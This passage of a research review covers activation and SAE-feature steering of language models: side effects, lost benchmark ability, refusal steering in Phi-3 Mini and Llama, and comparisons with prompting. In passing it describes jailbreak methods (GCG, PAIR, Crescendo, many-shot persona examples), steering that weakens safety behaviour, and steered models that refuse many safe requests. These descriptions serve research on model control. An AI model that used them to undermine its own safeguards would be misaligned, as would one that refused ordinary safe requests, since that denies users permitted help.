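Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested containment much more broadly in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They tried to steer three models on 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, initiative and detecting harmful intent. A judge scored every steered answer, about 128,000 per model, on all 67 behaviours. They used vectors computed from contrasting prompts, so their results apply only indirectly to SAE features.

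Steering failed to change the intended behaviour reliably for 15 to 20 of the 67 behaviours, depending on the model. When it worked, it also changed an average of 22 to 33 other behaviours. These changes were mostly modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, but steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. Whatever its purpose, steering tended to make answers either more elaborate or more terse, and this single pattern explained about 64% of the variation.

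Side effects often depended on which of two behaviours the researchers steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to be more thorough made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like this. Developers can't predict side effects just by measuring how similar two steering vectors are, because the similarity is the same in both directions. The best similarity measure explained no more than 23% of the variation in side effects.

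Ong and colleagues built a better forecast from ordinary answers, without any steering. They trained a probe r_j to detect each behaviour j at a later layer, and a matrix W to predict how a change at the steered layer would appear there. The forecast effect of steering with vector v_i on behaviour j is then

M̂_ij = ⟨W v_i, r_j⟩

which is large when the transported push lines up with the probe. Among the strongest tenth of its predictions, the method correctly forecast whether a behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. The forecast needed only about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers per model. It is too often wrong to replace testing, but it could help a developer decide what to test first.

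Two steering vectors with the same purpose can have different side effects, so each vector's effects need to be predicted separately. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compared two vectors meant to change the same type of hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B. One reduced a second type of hallucination, and the other made it worse.

For SAE features, Duan tried to predict both consistency and containment from facts available before steering, including how often a feature is active, which tokens it directly promotes, and how close its direction is to those of other features. Steering is contained if it disturbs few features in a later layer, relative to the size of its effect on the output. Duan used 300 features in each of four models, then selected features predicted to be clean or messy and steered with them on new text.

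In Llama 3.1 8B, the features expected to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer later features than those expected to be messy, but they were no more consistent. In GPT-2 small, they were better on both measures. In Pythia-70M, only consistency clearly improved, and in Gemma-2-2B, the only gain was a small reduction in the number of later features disturbed. The most useful predictor also differed between models, so a developer would first have to steer with some of a new model's features to learn which predictors are useful for it.

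*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for estimating how much steering a feature needs. The study looked for the lowest strength at which steering a feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features whose directions had close neighbours generally needed less steering, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B. The paper suggests that pushing along one direction also pushes along similar ones, so the effects add up if those also promote refusal.

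That overlap could also spread the effect to behaviours nobody wanted to change. In GPT-2 small, Duan found that features with close neighbours disturbed more features in later layers, with a correlation of 0.47. Khan and colleagues left side effects for future work. A developer who uses their method to find features that respond to weak steering may therefore be choosing the ones whose effects are hardest to limit to the intended behaviour.

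## What steering costs in general ability

Steering can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the chosen feature. O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and the research group EleutherAI measured this effect in a study of refusal in Phi-3 Mini, published in 2024 and revised in 2025. The steered model refused more dangerous requests but became much worse at school mathematics and general knowledge.

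### One refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

Of the 52 features the team tried, feature 22373 raised the refusal rate most. They clamped it to 10, which they considered a good balance between safety and usefulness, and to 12, for operators who care most about safety. They also tested the unsteered model with a system prompt that told it to avoid harmful content and to refuse users who kept trying to get around its safety instructions.

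The refusal rates below come from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, many of them written as role-play or hypothetical scenarios.

| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Clamp 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Clamp 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

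Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 stopped only about 5% more of the unsafe prompts but lowered Phi-3 Mini's scores by another 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. The MMLU result is worse than it looks, because guessing scores 25%. The model scored about 44 points above guessing without steering, but only 11 points above at clamp 12.

As with Goodfire's jailbreak trigger, false refusals add up because most requests are safe. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are unsafe. At the rates in the table, clamping to 10 would refuse about 32 more unsafe requests and about 3,400 more safe ones, or roughly 106 safe requests for each unsafe one. The system prompt would refuse 11 more unsafe requests and about 1,200 more safe ones, which is almost the same ratio. Steering therefore had a stronger effect on refusals than the system prompt but was about as selective. Unlike steering,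 the system prompt left the benchmark scores almost unchanged.

The figure of 3,400 is probably too high for ordinary traffic. Wild Guard's prompts are harder than most real requests, and some of the safe ones are written in the style of a jailbreak. A request for help with algebra would be much less likely to trigger a refusal.

Steering compared better with the system prompt on XSTest, which includes safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The unsteered model refused 21.6% of these safe prompts. Clamping to 10 raised the refusal rate to 36.4%, while the system prompt raised it to 55.2%.

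The team also ran Crescendo attacks, in which a second model leads the conversation from innocent questions to a harmful request over up to ten turns. These attacks succeeded 55.9% of the time without steering and 32.6% at clamp 12. The steering result is hard to compare with the system prompt's because the paper gives success rates of both 29.4% and 71.2% for what seems to be the same prompt. The researchers attribute such differences to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge.

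Another feature, 20528, gave a better trade-off. Clamping it to 12 raised refusals to 79.1% for unsafe Wild Guard prompts and to only 19.5% for safe ones. The GSM8K score fell modestly, to 76.9%, though MMLU still dropped to 57.5%. The main results therefore show how much ability the model lost with the most forceful refusal feature, and an operator who wanted a milder change could have chosen one that reduced ability less.

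Lower strengths reduced general ability even less, and they worked against one kind of attack. GCG attacks add a computed string of text to a harmful request so that the model begins its answer with a word like "Sure". When the team clamped both features to 4, the success rate of these attacks fell from 53.8% to 13%, while MMLU fell by 3 points and GSM8K rose by 2. PAIR attacks, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until it works, were much harder to stop. With feature 22373 clamped to 6, they still succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 91% without steering. Reducing this to 10% required a clamp of 12, the setting that severely lowered the benchmark scores.

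### Why refusals do not explain the lost scores

O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers and found none. The model attempted the questions and got them wrong. In one GSM8K problem, a building has 15 floors with 8 units each, and three quarters of the units are occupied. Asked how many were empty, the steered model answered 270, though the building has only 120 units and the right answer is 30.

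Accuracy also fell in subjects unrelated to danger. At clamp 12, it dropped from 89% to 41% in marketing and from 81% to 27% in high school world history. In college mathematics it fell only from 35% to 30%, but the model was already close to guessing there and had little accuracy to lose. Its mathematical ability did suffer, since its GSM8K score fell by more than half.

Part of the MMLU loss may come from a bias toward one answer letter rather than from lost knowledge. The correct answers are spread almost evenly over the letters A to D, but the steered model chose C far more often than any other letter. A model that always chose C would score about 25% regardless of how much knowledge it retained. This can't be the whole explanation for the loss in general ability, because GSM8K has no answer letters to choose from.

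### A philosophy feature and a second model

The researchers also steered Phi-3 Mini with feature 216, which makes it discuss Western philosophy, to check whether refusal steering had lowered the model's capability only by making it more cautious. Feature 216 lowered benchmark scores too, in some cases by more than the refusal feature had. The steered model gave the location of the United Nations headquarters correctly, but when asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, it said that "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing" had created them.

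Steering with this feature also made the model refuse safe requests almost as often as unsafe ones. In the preliminary search on 250 Wild Guard prompts, it refused 34% of the unsafe requests and 30% of the safe ones. Some of the responses counted as refusals may have been digressions. For example, when asked how to sabotage a neighbour's brakes, the model said that sabotage, as a philosophical concept, was not about physical objects.

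The second check used Llama 3.1 8B, again with a refusal feature from the sixth layer. The table shows results for the better of the two features the team tested. The numbers in the first column are not comparable with those for Phi-3 Mini.

| Clamp | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1.5 | 72.8% | 6.9% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
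| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| 4 | 84.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 0.4% |

Steering looks quite attractive at a strength of 1.5. The model's refusal rate rose by 13 percentage points on unsafe prompts and 4 points on safe ones, and its benchmark scores fell little or not at all. Doubling the strength to 3 raised the refusal rate on unsafe prompts by another 9 points, but the model lost almost all of its ability to do school mathematics.

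The paper's main table also lists 60.65% as the share of safe XSTest prompts that Llama refused at a clamp of 2.5, but this seems to be the GSM8K score printed in the wrong column. The appendix lists 8%, the same as without steering, so here too the model lost ability without refusing more of the safe prompts.

### Turning up "reasoning" features

Steering with a feature for reasoning might make a model more capable, even if steering with unrelated features makes it less capable. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, first tested whether such features exist. They collected candidate features that were much more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text, then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This was enough to activate between 45% and 90%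 of the candidates, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

The researchers examined 248 of the remaining features with the help of Gemini 3 Pro. None met their definition of a reasoning feature. For example, many responded to phrases like "Let's break down", whether or not any reasoning followed, and were inactive when reasoning was worded differently.

In a small additional test, they steered Gemma-3-12B with its top three candidate features, one at a time, adding each at twice its highest recorded activation. AIME is a mathematics competition for high school students, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

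| Feature steered | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

None of the three features improved either score. The paper's abstract describes the changes as minimal, which is true only of feature 578. The smaller AIME differences could be due to chance, since a year's competition has only 30 problems. With the other two features, the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Ma and colleagues tried only one steering strength and did not steer in random directions for comparison, so the drop may have little to do with reasoning. Still, a customer who searched a catalogue for "reasoning" and strengthened the first feature listed could easily have made the model worse.

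### Larger models and other methods

Phi-3 Mini is a small model, and larger ones may lose less ability when steered. *Mind the Performance Gap* tested the default settings of Auto Steer on both of Ember's models, using 171 MMLU questions and 14 behaviours, such as being concise, humorous or educational. The models had to write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Accuracy fell from 64% to 46% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 86% to 73% on Llama 3.3 70B. Asking for the same behaviours in a prompt did not lower accuracy, so the behaviours themselves did not cause the drop.

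The loss of accuracy varied greatly between behaviours. The 8B model scored 61% when steered to be concise but only 25% when steered to be educational. The 70B model scored 62% when steered to be educational and 36% when steered to be motivational. The larger model lost less on average, but its size may not be the reason, because its default steering strengths may have been gentler. The researchers counted any answer without the required tag as wrong, so the scores don't separate wrong answers from unusable ones. That is reasonable from a customer's point of view, but it makes the cause of the loss harder to identify.

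*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested vectors instead of SAE features on Llama 3.3 70B and found a much smaller loss in general ability. With its most robust method, the model stayed within about 3 MMLU points of its unsteered score at every strength tested. Another method lowered the score far more when steering for honesty, because it also altered tokens that needed no correction. Changing a large model's activations evidently need not cause large losses.

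*Angular Steering* (2025) tests a method that rotates an activation within a plane instead of adding to it, so the activation keeps its length. Here too, scores on a set of shortened benchmarks held up at nearly all angles and sometimes rose. The exception was the small model Qwen2.5-3B, which scored worse at about a third of the angles. The paper attributes this to interference between features in the chosen plane and suggests that smaller models are more prone to it.

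Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They ran 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models and measured 11 kinds of side effect, from mathematics and fluency to social bias. Side effects generally grew as steering became more effective. With SAE features, they were large relative to what steering achieved. On the 9B model, at the best single strength, steering raised the score for including the concept by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered the score for relevance to the user's instruction by 0.30 and the score for fluency by 0.23.

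Developers can also limit steering to training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this use of persona vectors, which represent character traits and which Anthropic has studied. If fine-tuning data would also teach the model an unwanted trait, the developer can add the vector for that trait during training. The model then doesn't have to shift in that direction to fit the data, so it doesn't learn the trait. The finished model runs without steering, which avoids the damage that steering does at run time. The training could still change the model's abilities, so the developer would have to run the benchmarks before and after.

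### Where the loss comes from

At least three things could reduce a steered model's ability. The SAE's copy of the activation may be inaccurate, the steering may be too strong, or the feature's direction may overlap with others that the model needs for unrelated tasks.

Inaccuracy in the SAE's copy of the model's activations can't explain the results for Phi-3 Mini. Using the copy without steering lowered the model's MMLU score by only about 2 points and didn't lower its GSM8K score. In the steered runs, O'Brien and colleagues added the error term back, which corrects the inaccuracy. Steering vectors don't need an SAE, so an inaccurate copy can't explain the losses they cause either.

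It is harder to separate the other two. Duan gives an approximation that helps. For a small push of strength a along a direction d, the activation of a later feature j changes by roughly

Δu_j ≈ a (g_j · d)

where g_j shows how sensitive feature j is to a change in each number of the activation. The change is zero only if g_j and d are at right angles. Because of superposition, many directions are only nearly at right angles, so almost any push will slightly disturb some features that the operator never meant to touch.

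The formula also suggests a way to test whether damage comes from overlap or from the size of the push. Reversing the push changes the sign of a, so it should reverse the effect of any overlap. If pushing one way harms a skill through overlap, pushing the other way should tend to help it or at least do less harm, whereas damage from size should appear in both directions.

Yang and colleagues ran this test on the 2B model and found signs of overlap. Some weak pushes raised its MMLU score above the unsteered level, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. At greater strengths, the size of the push matters more than its direction. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) steered Mistral 7B in both directions and counted answers that were nearly empty or stuck in a loop. These made up at most 20% of answers at strengths from −2.5 to 2.5, but at least 80% at −6 and at 6 or more.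 Anthropic's finding that 29 features had the same sweet spot also suggests that size matters whatever the feature.

Size alone can't explain the results for Phi-3 Mini, however. Its SAE gives every feature's direction the same length, so clamping either of two inactive features to 12 pushes the activation equally far. Yet GSM8K fell to 35.6% with feature 22373 and only to 76.9% with feature 20528, so the first direction must interfere with mathematics much more than the second. When the team clamped both at once, a larger push than either alone, GSM8K fell to 8.3% and MMLU to 26%, about the level of guessing. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's results for Llama 3.1 8B also suggest that direction matters, since random pushes as large as the damaging ones broke none of the model's answers. Most likely, overlap determines which skills suffer first, and a large enough push damages everything, perhaps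 because later layers have never had to process such an activation.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the refusal feature is naturally present in exam questions. They multiplied its existing value instead of clamping it, which would change nothing if the value were zero. Multiplying by 100 lowered the MMLU score by only a point, but multiplying by 500 reduced it to 1.8%. They concluded that the feature is present in these harmless questions. This is weak evidence that the model uses the feature to answer them, because the multiplication came before the step where the SAE discards all but the 32 strongest features. A value that must be multiplied by several hundred to have much effect may be noise. They do not claim to know what caused the losses.

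Some of the apparent loss may also come from how researchers score answers. *Angular Steering* reports that its models often solved a GSM8K problem correctly but lost the mark because of how they formatted the answer. Distinguishing formatting errors from lost ability requires reading a sample of the answers marked wrong, as the Phi-3 team did when they looked for refusals.

### What an intact MMLU score can miss

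Many studies use MMLU as their main check for damage, but it tests only a small part of what a model does. Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options instead of having it write an answer, so steering had to leave only one prediction intact for each question. In a long answer, steering alters the prediction of every token. The model also reads what it has already written, so an early mistake, such as a wrong number in a calculation, can spoil everything after it.

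Testing Llama 3.1 8B only on MMLU would have shown a moderate loss and missed a nearly total loss on GSM8K. At a clamp of 3, the model kept more than three quarters of its MMLU score but less than a tenth of its GSM8K score. The other refusal feature the team tried in Llama had a similar effect, leaving scores of 57.6% on MMLU and 6.8% on GSM8K.

Steering sometimes harms short answers more than long ones. Clamping the two Phi-3 features to 6 lowered MMLU by 7 points but GSM8K by less than 1. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, MMLU was more sensitive to steering than either of two benchmarks that judge open-ended answers. Yang and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods changed from one measure to another, so no single benchmark can replace the others.

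*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, making jailbreaks more successful, while hardly changing its accuracy on MMLU and trivia questions. The changes in thoroughness that Ong and colleagues observed would not show up in MMLU scores either, although a customer might notice them at once.

Agent tasks are even more demanding, because they can take dozens of steps and a mistake in any one may ruin the result. Suppose an unsteered agent gets each step right 99% of the time, steering lowers this to 98%, and the agent never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of completing a 50-step task would fall from about 61% to 36%, even though a one-point drop on MMLU would look negligible.

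## How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

In January 2025, a month after Goodfire launched Ember, Wu and colleagues at Stanford published *AXBENCH*, the kind of comparison that Ember's launch material lacked. *AXBENCH* tested how well prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of steering could bring a given concept into a model's answer to an ordinary request, much as Golden Gate Claude brought up the Golden Gate Bridge. Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning, and steering with SAE features was far behind both.

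### How AXBENCH scored the methods

The researchers used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in the larger Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they drew ten instructions from a public collection and used five only to choose the steering strength. Prompting and fine-tuning had no strength to adjust, so only steering received this extra tuning for each concept.

The judge gave each answer a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and the answer's score was the harmonic mean of the three marks. Marks of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a zero on any of the three gives 0, so the only possible scores are 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.

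| Method | How it brings in the concept | 2B model | 9B model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts an instruction about the concept before the request | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations of the input tokens | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction both to detect the concept and to produce it | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
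| Difference in means | Adds the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Adds the direction of the feature whose label names the concept | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

At least 83% of the answers with SAE steering scored zero, meaning they left out the concept, ignored the request or were unreadable. This follows from the average of 0.165, because any answer that scores above zero scores at least 1. With prompting, somewhere between 11% and 55% of the answers scored zero.

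Prompting led only on the larger model, Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma-2-2B, LoReFT did equally well. Moving from the 2B to the 9B model raised prompting's score by half and changed the other scores in the table by no more than about 10%. A better model follows written instructions better, but making a fixed change to its activations may work no better than it does on a weaker model.

Prompting also took the least preparation. GPT-4o-mini wrote each instruction from the concept's description alone, while the trained methods learned from up to 144 examples per concept. However, each example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so a full set cost under a cent.

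AXBENCH tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept, such as baseball, into every answer. Few businesses want this, and a method that is bad at it might still be good at making answers more formal. But the test is also lenient towards steering, because the instruction mark depends only on whether the answer is on the right topic, so a wrong answer can get full marks. As Yang and colleagues point out, AXBENCH measures side effects only through that mark and the one for fluency. It would have missed most of the damage to Phi-3 Mini's arithmetic, which steering caused and a system prompt did not.

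### Whether poor labels explain the result

AXBENCH took its concepts from the automatic labels of SAE features, so a wrong label put only SAE steering at a disadvantage. The other methods used the label's text, or examples that GPT-4o-mini had written to fit it, while SAE steering used a feature that may never have represented the labelled concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the labels partly explained the poor SAE scores.

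Their results on detecting concepts support this. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, features chosen by label scored 0.695 at detecting whether a text contained the concept. When the researchers instead chose the feature that best separated their labelled examples, the score rose to 0.917, so the labels often identified the wrong feature. But steering with these better detectors scored 0.157, slightly less than steering with the features chosen by label. Linear probes were better still at detection, scoring 0.940, but worse at steering, scoring 0.098.

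*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found, across several tasks and steering methods, that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour did not give the best steering.

### Choosing features by their effect

In May 2025, Arad and colleagues replied to AXBENCH with a method for choosing features by their effect on the output. For each feature, they passed its direction through the model's last step, which turns activations into token scores, and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most. They then steered strongly with the feature while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and checked whether any of those tokens became likely. This gives the feature's output score, which takes about six seconds to compute and needs no examples of the concept.

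They then repeated the AXBENCH test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The table shows their results alongside those of Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |
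| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Steering with selected SAE features came close to LoRA at layer 20 and beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31, but it still scored only about half as high as prompting.

The two- to threefold improvement that the paper describes is relative to Wu and colleagues' scores. When Arad and colleagues repeated the test themselves, choosing better features raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31, compared with no selection. The rest of the improvement must come from differences between the two tests. Arad and colleagues used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and drew their own sample of instructions. They also averaged each of the three marks over five answers before taking the harmonic mean, which can give a higher score than marking each answer separately. Suppose there are two fluent answers, one full of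 the concept but ignoring the request, and the other following the request but omitting the concept. Each would score zero separately, but averaging first gives marks of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2.

A second difficulty is that the higher scores cover only the features that passed. In a sample from all layers of the two Gemma models, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. Prompting was scored on every concept on the list, but a customer whose concept belongs to a rejected feature would have no feature to steer with. The output score is still a sensible check, since an operator can use it to learn in seconds that a feature is unlikely to work.

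### Choosing labels to fit the features

Jørgensen and Hansen, in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), blamed the features' labels and replaced them. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their questions by topic. For every feature and tag, they measured whether the feature was active on most posts with the tag and few without it. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They clamped each feature at 20 different strengths while Gemma-2-9B answered 20 instructions. They chose the best strength for each feature separately and tested it on answers they had not used to choose it.

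For several forums, the SAE features scored about as well as LoRA had in AXBENCH, at around 0.6. They still scored lower than prompting, which also improved because the new labels were simpler. The new labels might have helped LoRA too, but Jørgensen and Hansen took its scores from AXBENCH and did not train it on them, so the comparison with LoRA is less reliable.

Steering scored nearly as well as prompting on the concept alone, so a well-matched feature can evidently put its concept into a text almost as dependably as an instruction can. Steering lost most of its points on the rest of the answer. When the researchers turned up an alcohol feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model correctly answered "Bonsoir" but then warned against excessive drinking, which scored 1.5. When they turned up a China feature and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model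 gave a guide to Beijing, which scored zero.

The judge made mistakes. With an ornithology feature turned up, the model wrote that Walt Disney had started life as "a rather plain, mousey-looking bird", but the judge did not detect the concept. Errors like this lower the scores for steering, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the judge was biased towards any one method.

Matching SAE features to tags loses much of what made SAEs attractive. Training an SAE doesn't require anyone to collect examples of each concept, but the matching needs at least 50 tagged posts per concept, plus many more posts on other subjects for comparison. With about as many examples, a developer could train a direction for the exact concept they want. The matching also starts from features that happen to fit a tag well, so it may not find one for a concept that a customer requests.

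The result also did not carry over to another model, as Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a public set of SAEs. Although they wrote their paper to defend SAEs, they call steering an exercise in "controlled damage" that is less useful in production than in research.

### An outside trial of Goodfire's API

AXBENCH used Google's public SAEs and labels, so Goodfire's own product, Ember, might have performed better. An independent researcher tested Ember for a week in January 2025, using both of its Llama models. The test covered ten goals, such as being professional, creative or technical, with 30 prompts for each.

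The researcher mainly tested Auto Steer, which generates examples with and without the requested behaviour, finds features that distinguish them, and optimises the strengths of those features. One alternative was to add the goal to the end of the prompt, and another was to combine this addition with Auto Steer. In the remaining method, Llama 3.3 70B chose three of the ten features most relevant to the goal and set their strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence on scales from 1 to 5.

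Adding a few words to the prompt matched or beat steering on most goals and left the answers as coherent as before. Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and still changed the behaviour less. In one case, the researcher steered a model to be more creative and asked for a story about a magical forest, but it kept repeating words like "ideas" and "creative". The features seem to have represented talk about creativity rather than creative writing.

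Two results were better for Goodfire. On the 70B model, the features that Llama chose did better than Auto Steer on both scales, so Auto Steer's poor performance was partly due to how it selected features. Combining prompting with Auto Steer changed behaviour the most, by about 0.4 points, though coherence still fell. A customer who wanted a strong effect and could tolerate some clumsy text might have accepted that.

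This was a small study with arbitrary goals, and Goodfire later updated its software. But the study tested the product customers could buy, using the kind of request they would make, and its results agree with Deng's later conclusion that the API worked less well than prompting.

### The Eiffel Tower model

The attempt to build an Eiffel Tower version of Golden Gate Claude covers only one concept, but it is useful because far more work went into steering that concept than was possible for each of the 500 concepts in AXBENCH.

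The right steering strength depended on the question. At a strength of 8, Llama 3.1 8B answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced gibberish. Asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. Over 50 prompts, the best strength was about half the typical length of an activation at that layer, or roughly twice the feature's highest recorded value. Anthropic had usually needed five to ten times the highest value with Claude, but with Llama anything above about four times almost always ruined the text.

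The project then used 400 new prompts to compare steering at the best strength with a system prompt that told the model to mention the tower in every response. On the AXBENCH scale, with a different judge, the prompt scored 1.67 and steering 0.44. Steering's average marks were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those three averages would be 1.00, more than double the actual score. The actual score is lower because it takes the harmonic mean for each response before averaging, and the concept and a good answer seldom appeared in the same response.

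Clamping the feature made the model mention the tower more often than adding a fixed amount, without reducing fluency. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite with Gemma, so which method works better may depend on the model or the concept. Favouring likelier tokens and penalising words the model had already used also reduced repetition, the main cause of the low fluency.

Surprisingly, steering with several features was only marginally better than steering with one. The project found 19 features for the Eiffel Tower across seven layers, chose eight from the middle layers, and ran an automatic search for the best combination of strengths. With two features, or with all eight, fluency improved a little, but the tower appeared slightly less often than with one. The features may have been near-copies of one another, or the search may have missed the best combination because its scores were very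 noisy.

All this effort made steering work better than AXBENCH's results would suggest, but one paragraph of instructions was still much more effective. A company that wants a model to keep mentioning something would have little reason to steer it rather than prompt it.

### Exchanging steering for examples

Prompting and steering may have more in common than these comparisons suggest. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats both as ways to change how strongly a model believes that a concept applies. Bissell described this work as predicting how many examples a many-shot jailbreak needs.

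The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want." Before each question they placed up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They also steered towards or away from the persona with a difference-in-means vector, and recorded the probability that the model would answer as the persona would. Their formula for the result is

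log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that the answer fits the persona divided by the probability that it doesn't, so zero means a 50% chance that it fits. The steering strength is m, the number of examples is N, and the model's initial leaning is b, which is negative for a persona it normally rejects. The numbers a and γ set how much steering and examples count, respectively, and α makes each new example count for less than the one before.

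The steering term and the examples term are added together, so one can replace the other. With invented values of a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are 2m − 6 + √N. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples to reach a probability of 50%. Steering towards the persona at m = 1 reduces this to 16, and at m = 3 the model needs none. Steering away from it at m = −1 raises the number to 64.

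The formula also explains why steering can seem to do nothing and then suddenly have a large effect. With 16 examples in the prompt, raising the steering strength m from 0 to 2 would increase the probability from 12% to 88%. For steering strengths the researchers hadn't used to fit the formula, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's real probabilities. The formula also worked on two other models of similar size.

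If this holds more widely, steering has no special power over a behaviour that a good prompt can also produce. Its advantages would be practical, because it takes up no space in the prompt and the user can't delete it. Steering against a behaviour would make it somewhat harder to elicit but wouldn't prevent it. In the invented case, a developer who steers away from the persona forces an attacker to supply 64 examples instead of 36.

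The evidence is narrower than that conclusion. The formula describes average answers to questions with fixed options, mostly yes or no. Bigelow and colleagues did not test SAE features, the relationship no longer held at large steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect in one small model. The formula also covers only the intended behaviour, so steering and a set of examples that make the same answer equally likely could do very different amounts of damage to the model's other behaviour.

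*Steer Like the LLM* suggests one reason why they might. Its authors, Heyman and Vandeputte, measured how an instruction changes a model's activations from token to token. The change was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard on all of them. They therefore trained a steering method to copy the pattern:

x' = x + α·λ(x)·z

Here z is the direction, α is the overall strength, and λ(x) is a small probe that uses the activation at each token to set how strongly to steer it. This method did better than existing steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AXBENCH and on personas. Prompting did better on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as length limits.

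This result is among the best for steering, but the method depends on prompting. It learns from answers that a prompt has already produced, so the developer must first have a prompt that works. Steering then makes sense only if it offers something the prompt can't.

### Where steering might still win

Steering may work better than prompting when the desired quality is hard to put into an instruction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested a steering method that learns from contrasting examples. Prompting remained the best method on AXBENCH, but steering beat it on TruthfulQA and on tests of personality and emotion, on all three models in the study. An instruction to be truthful gives a model little information about how to answer, but examples of true and false answers might provide a useful direction for steering.

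Steering also compares less well with prompting when the request is more specific. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared prompts with steering vectors for personality, sentiment and language features, at three levels of detail. Steering could match or beat prompting at the coarsest level but fell well behind at the two finer ones, while prompting did about equally well at all three. So steering may be able to make a model generally cheerful, but prompting is the better choice for a particular kind of cheerfulness.

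Graded control was one of Goodfire's main selling points, and prompts seem weak at it. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a slider with prompts containing a number, such as "formality: 2/7". For 29 of 35 qualities, moving the slider changed the text more than changing the number did. In a study with 12 users, sliders and similar controls also helped them get closer to the result they wanted.

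But their slider adjusts the probabilities of the next token according to a phrase in the user's prompt, rather than steering features. It needs no training or catalogue of concepts. *PIVOT* (2026), which does steer activations, trained vectors to make an AI tutor use particular teaching moves. The tutor made the chosen move more often as the strength rose to a moderate setting. Beyond that, it made the move less often, and its answers became much less relevant and fluent. A company could offer its users a slider for steering strength, but it would have to block the upper part of the range.

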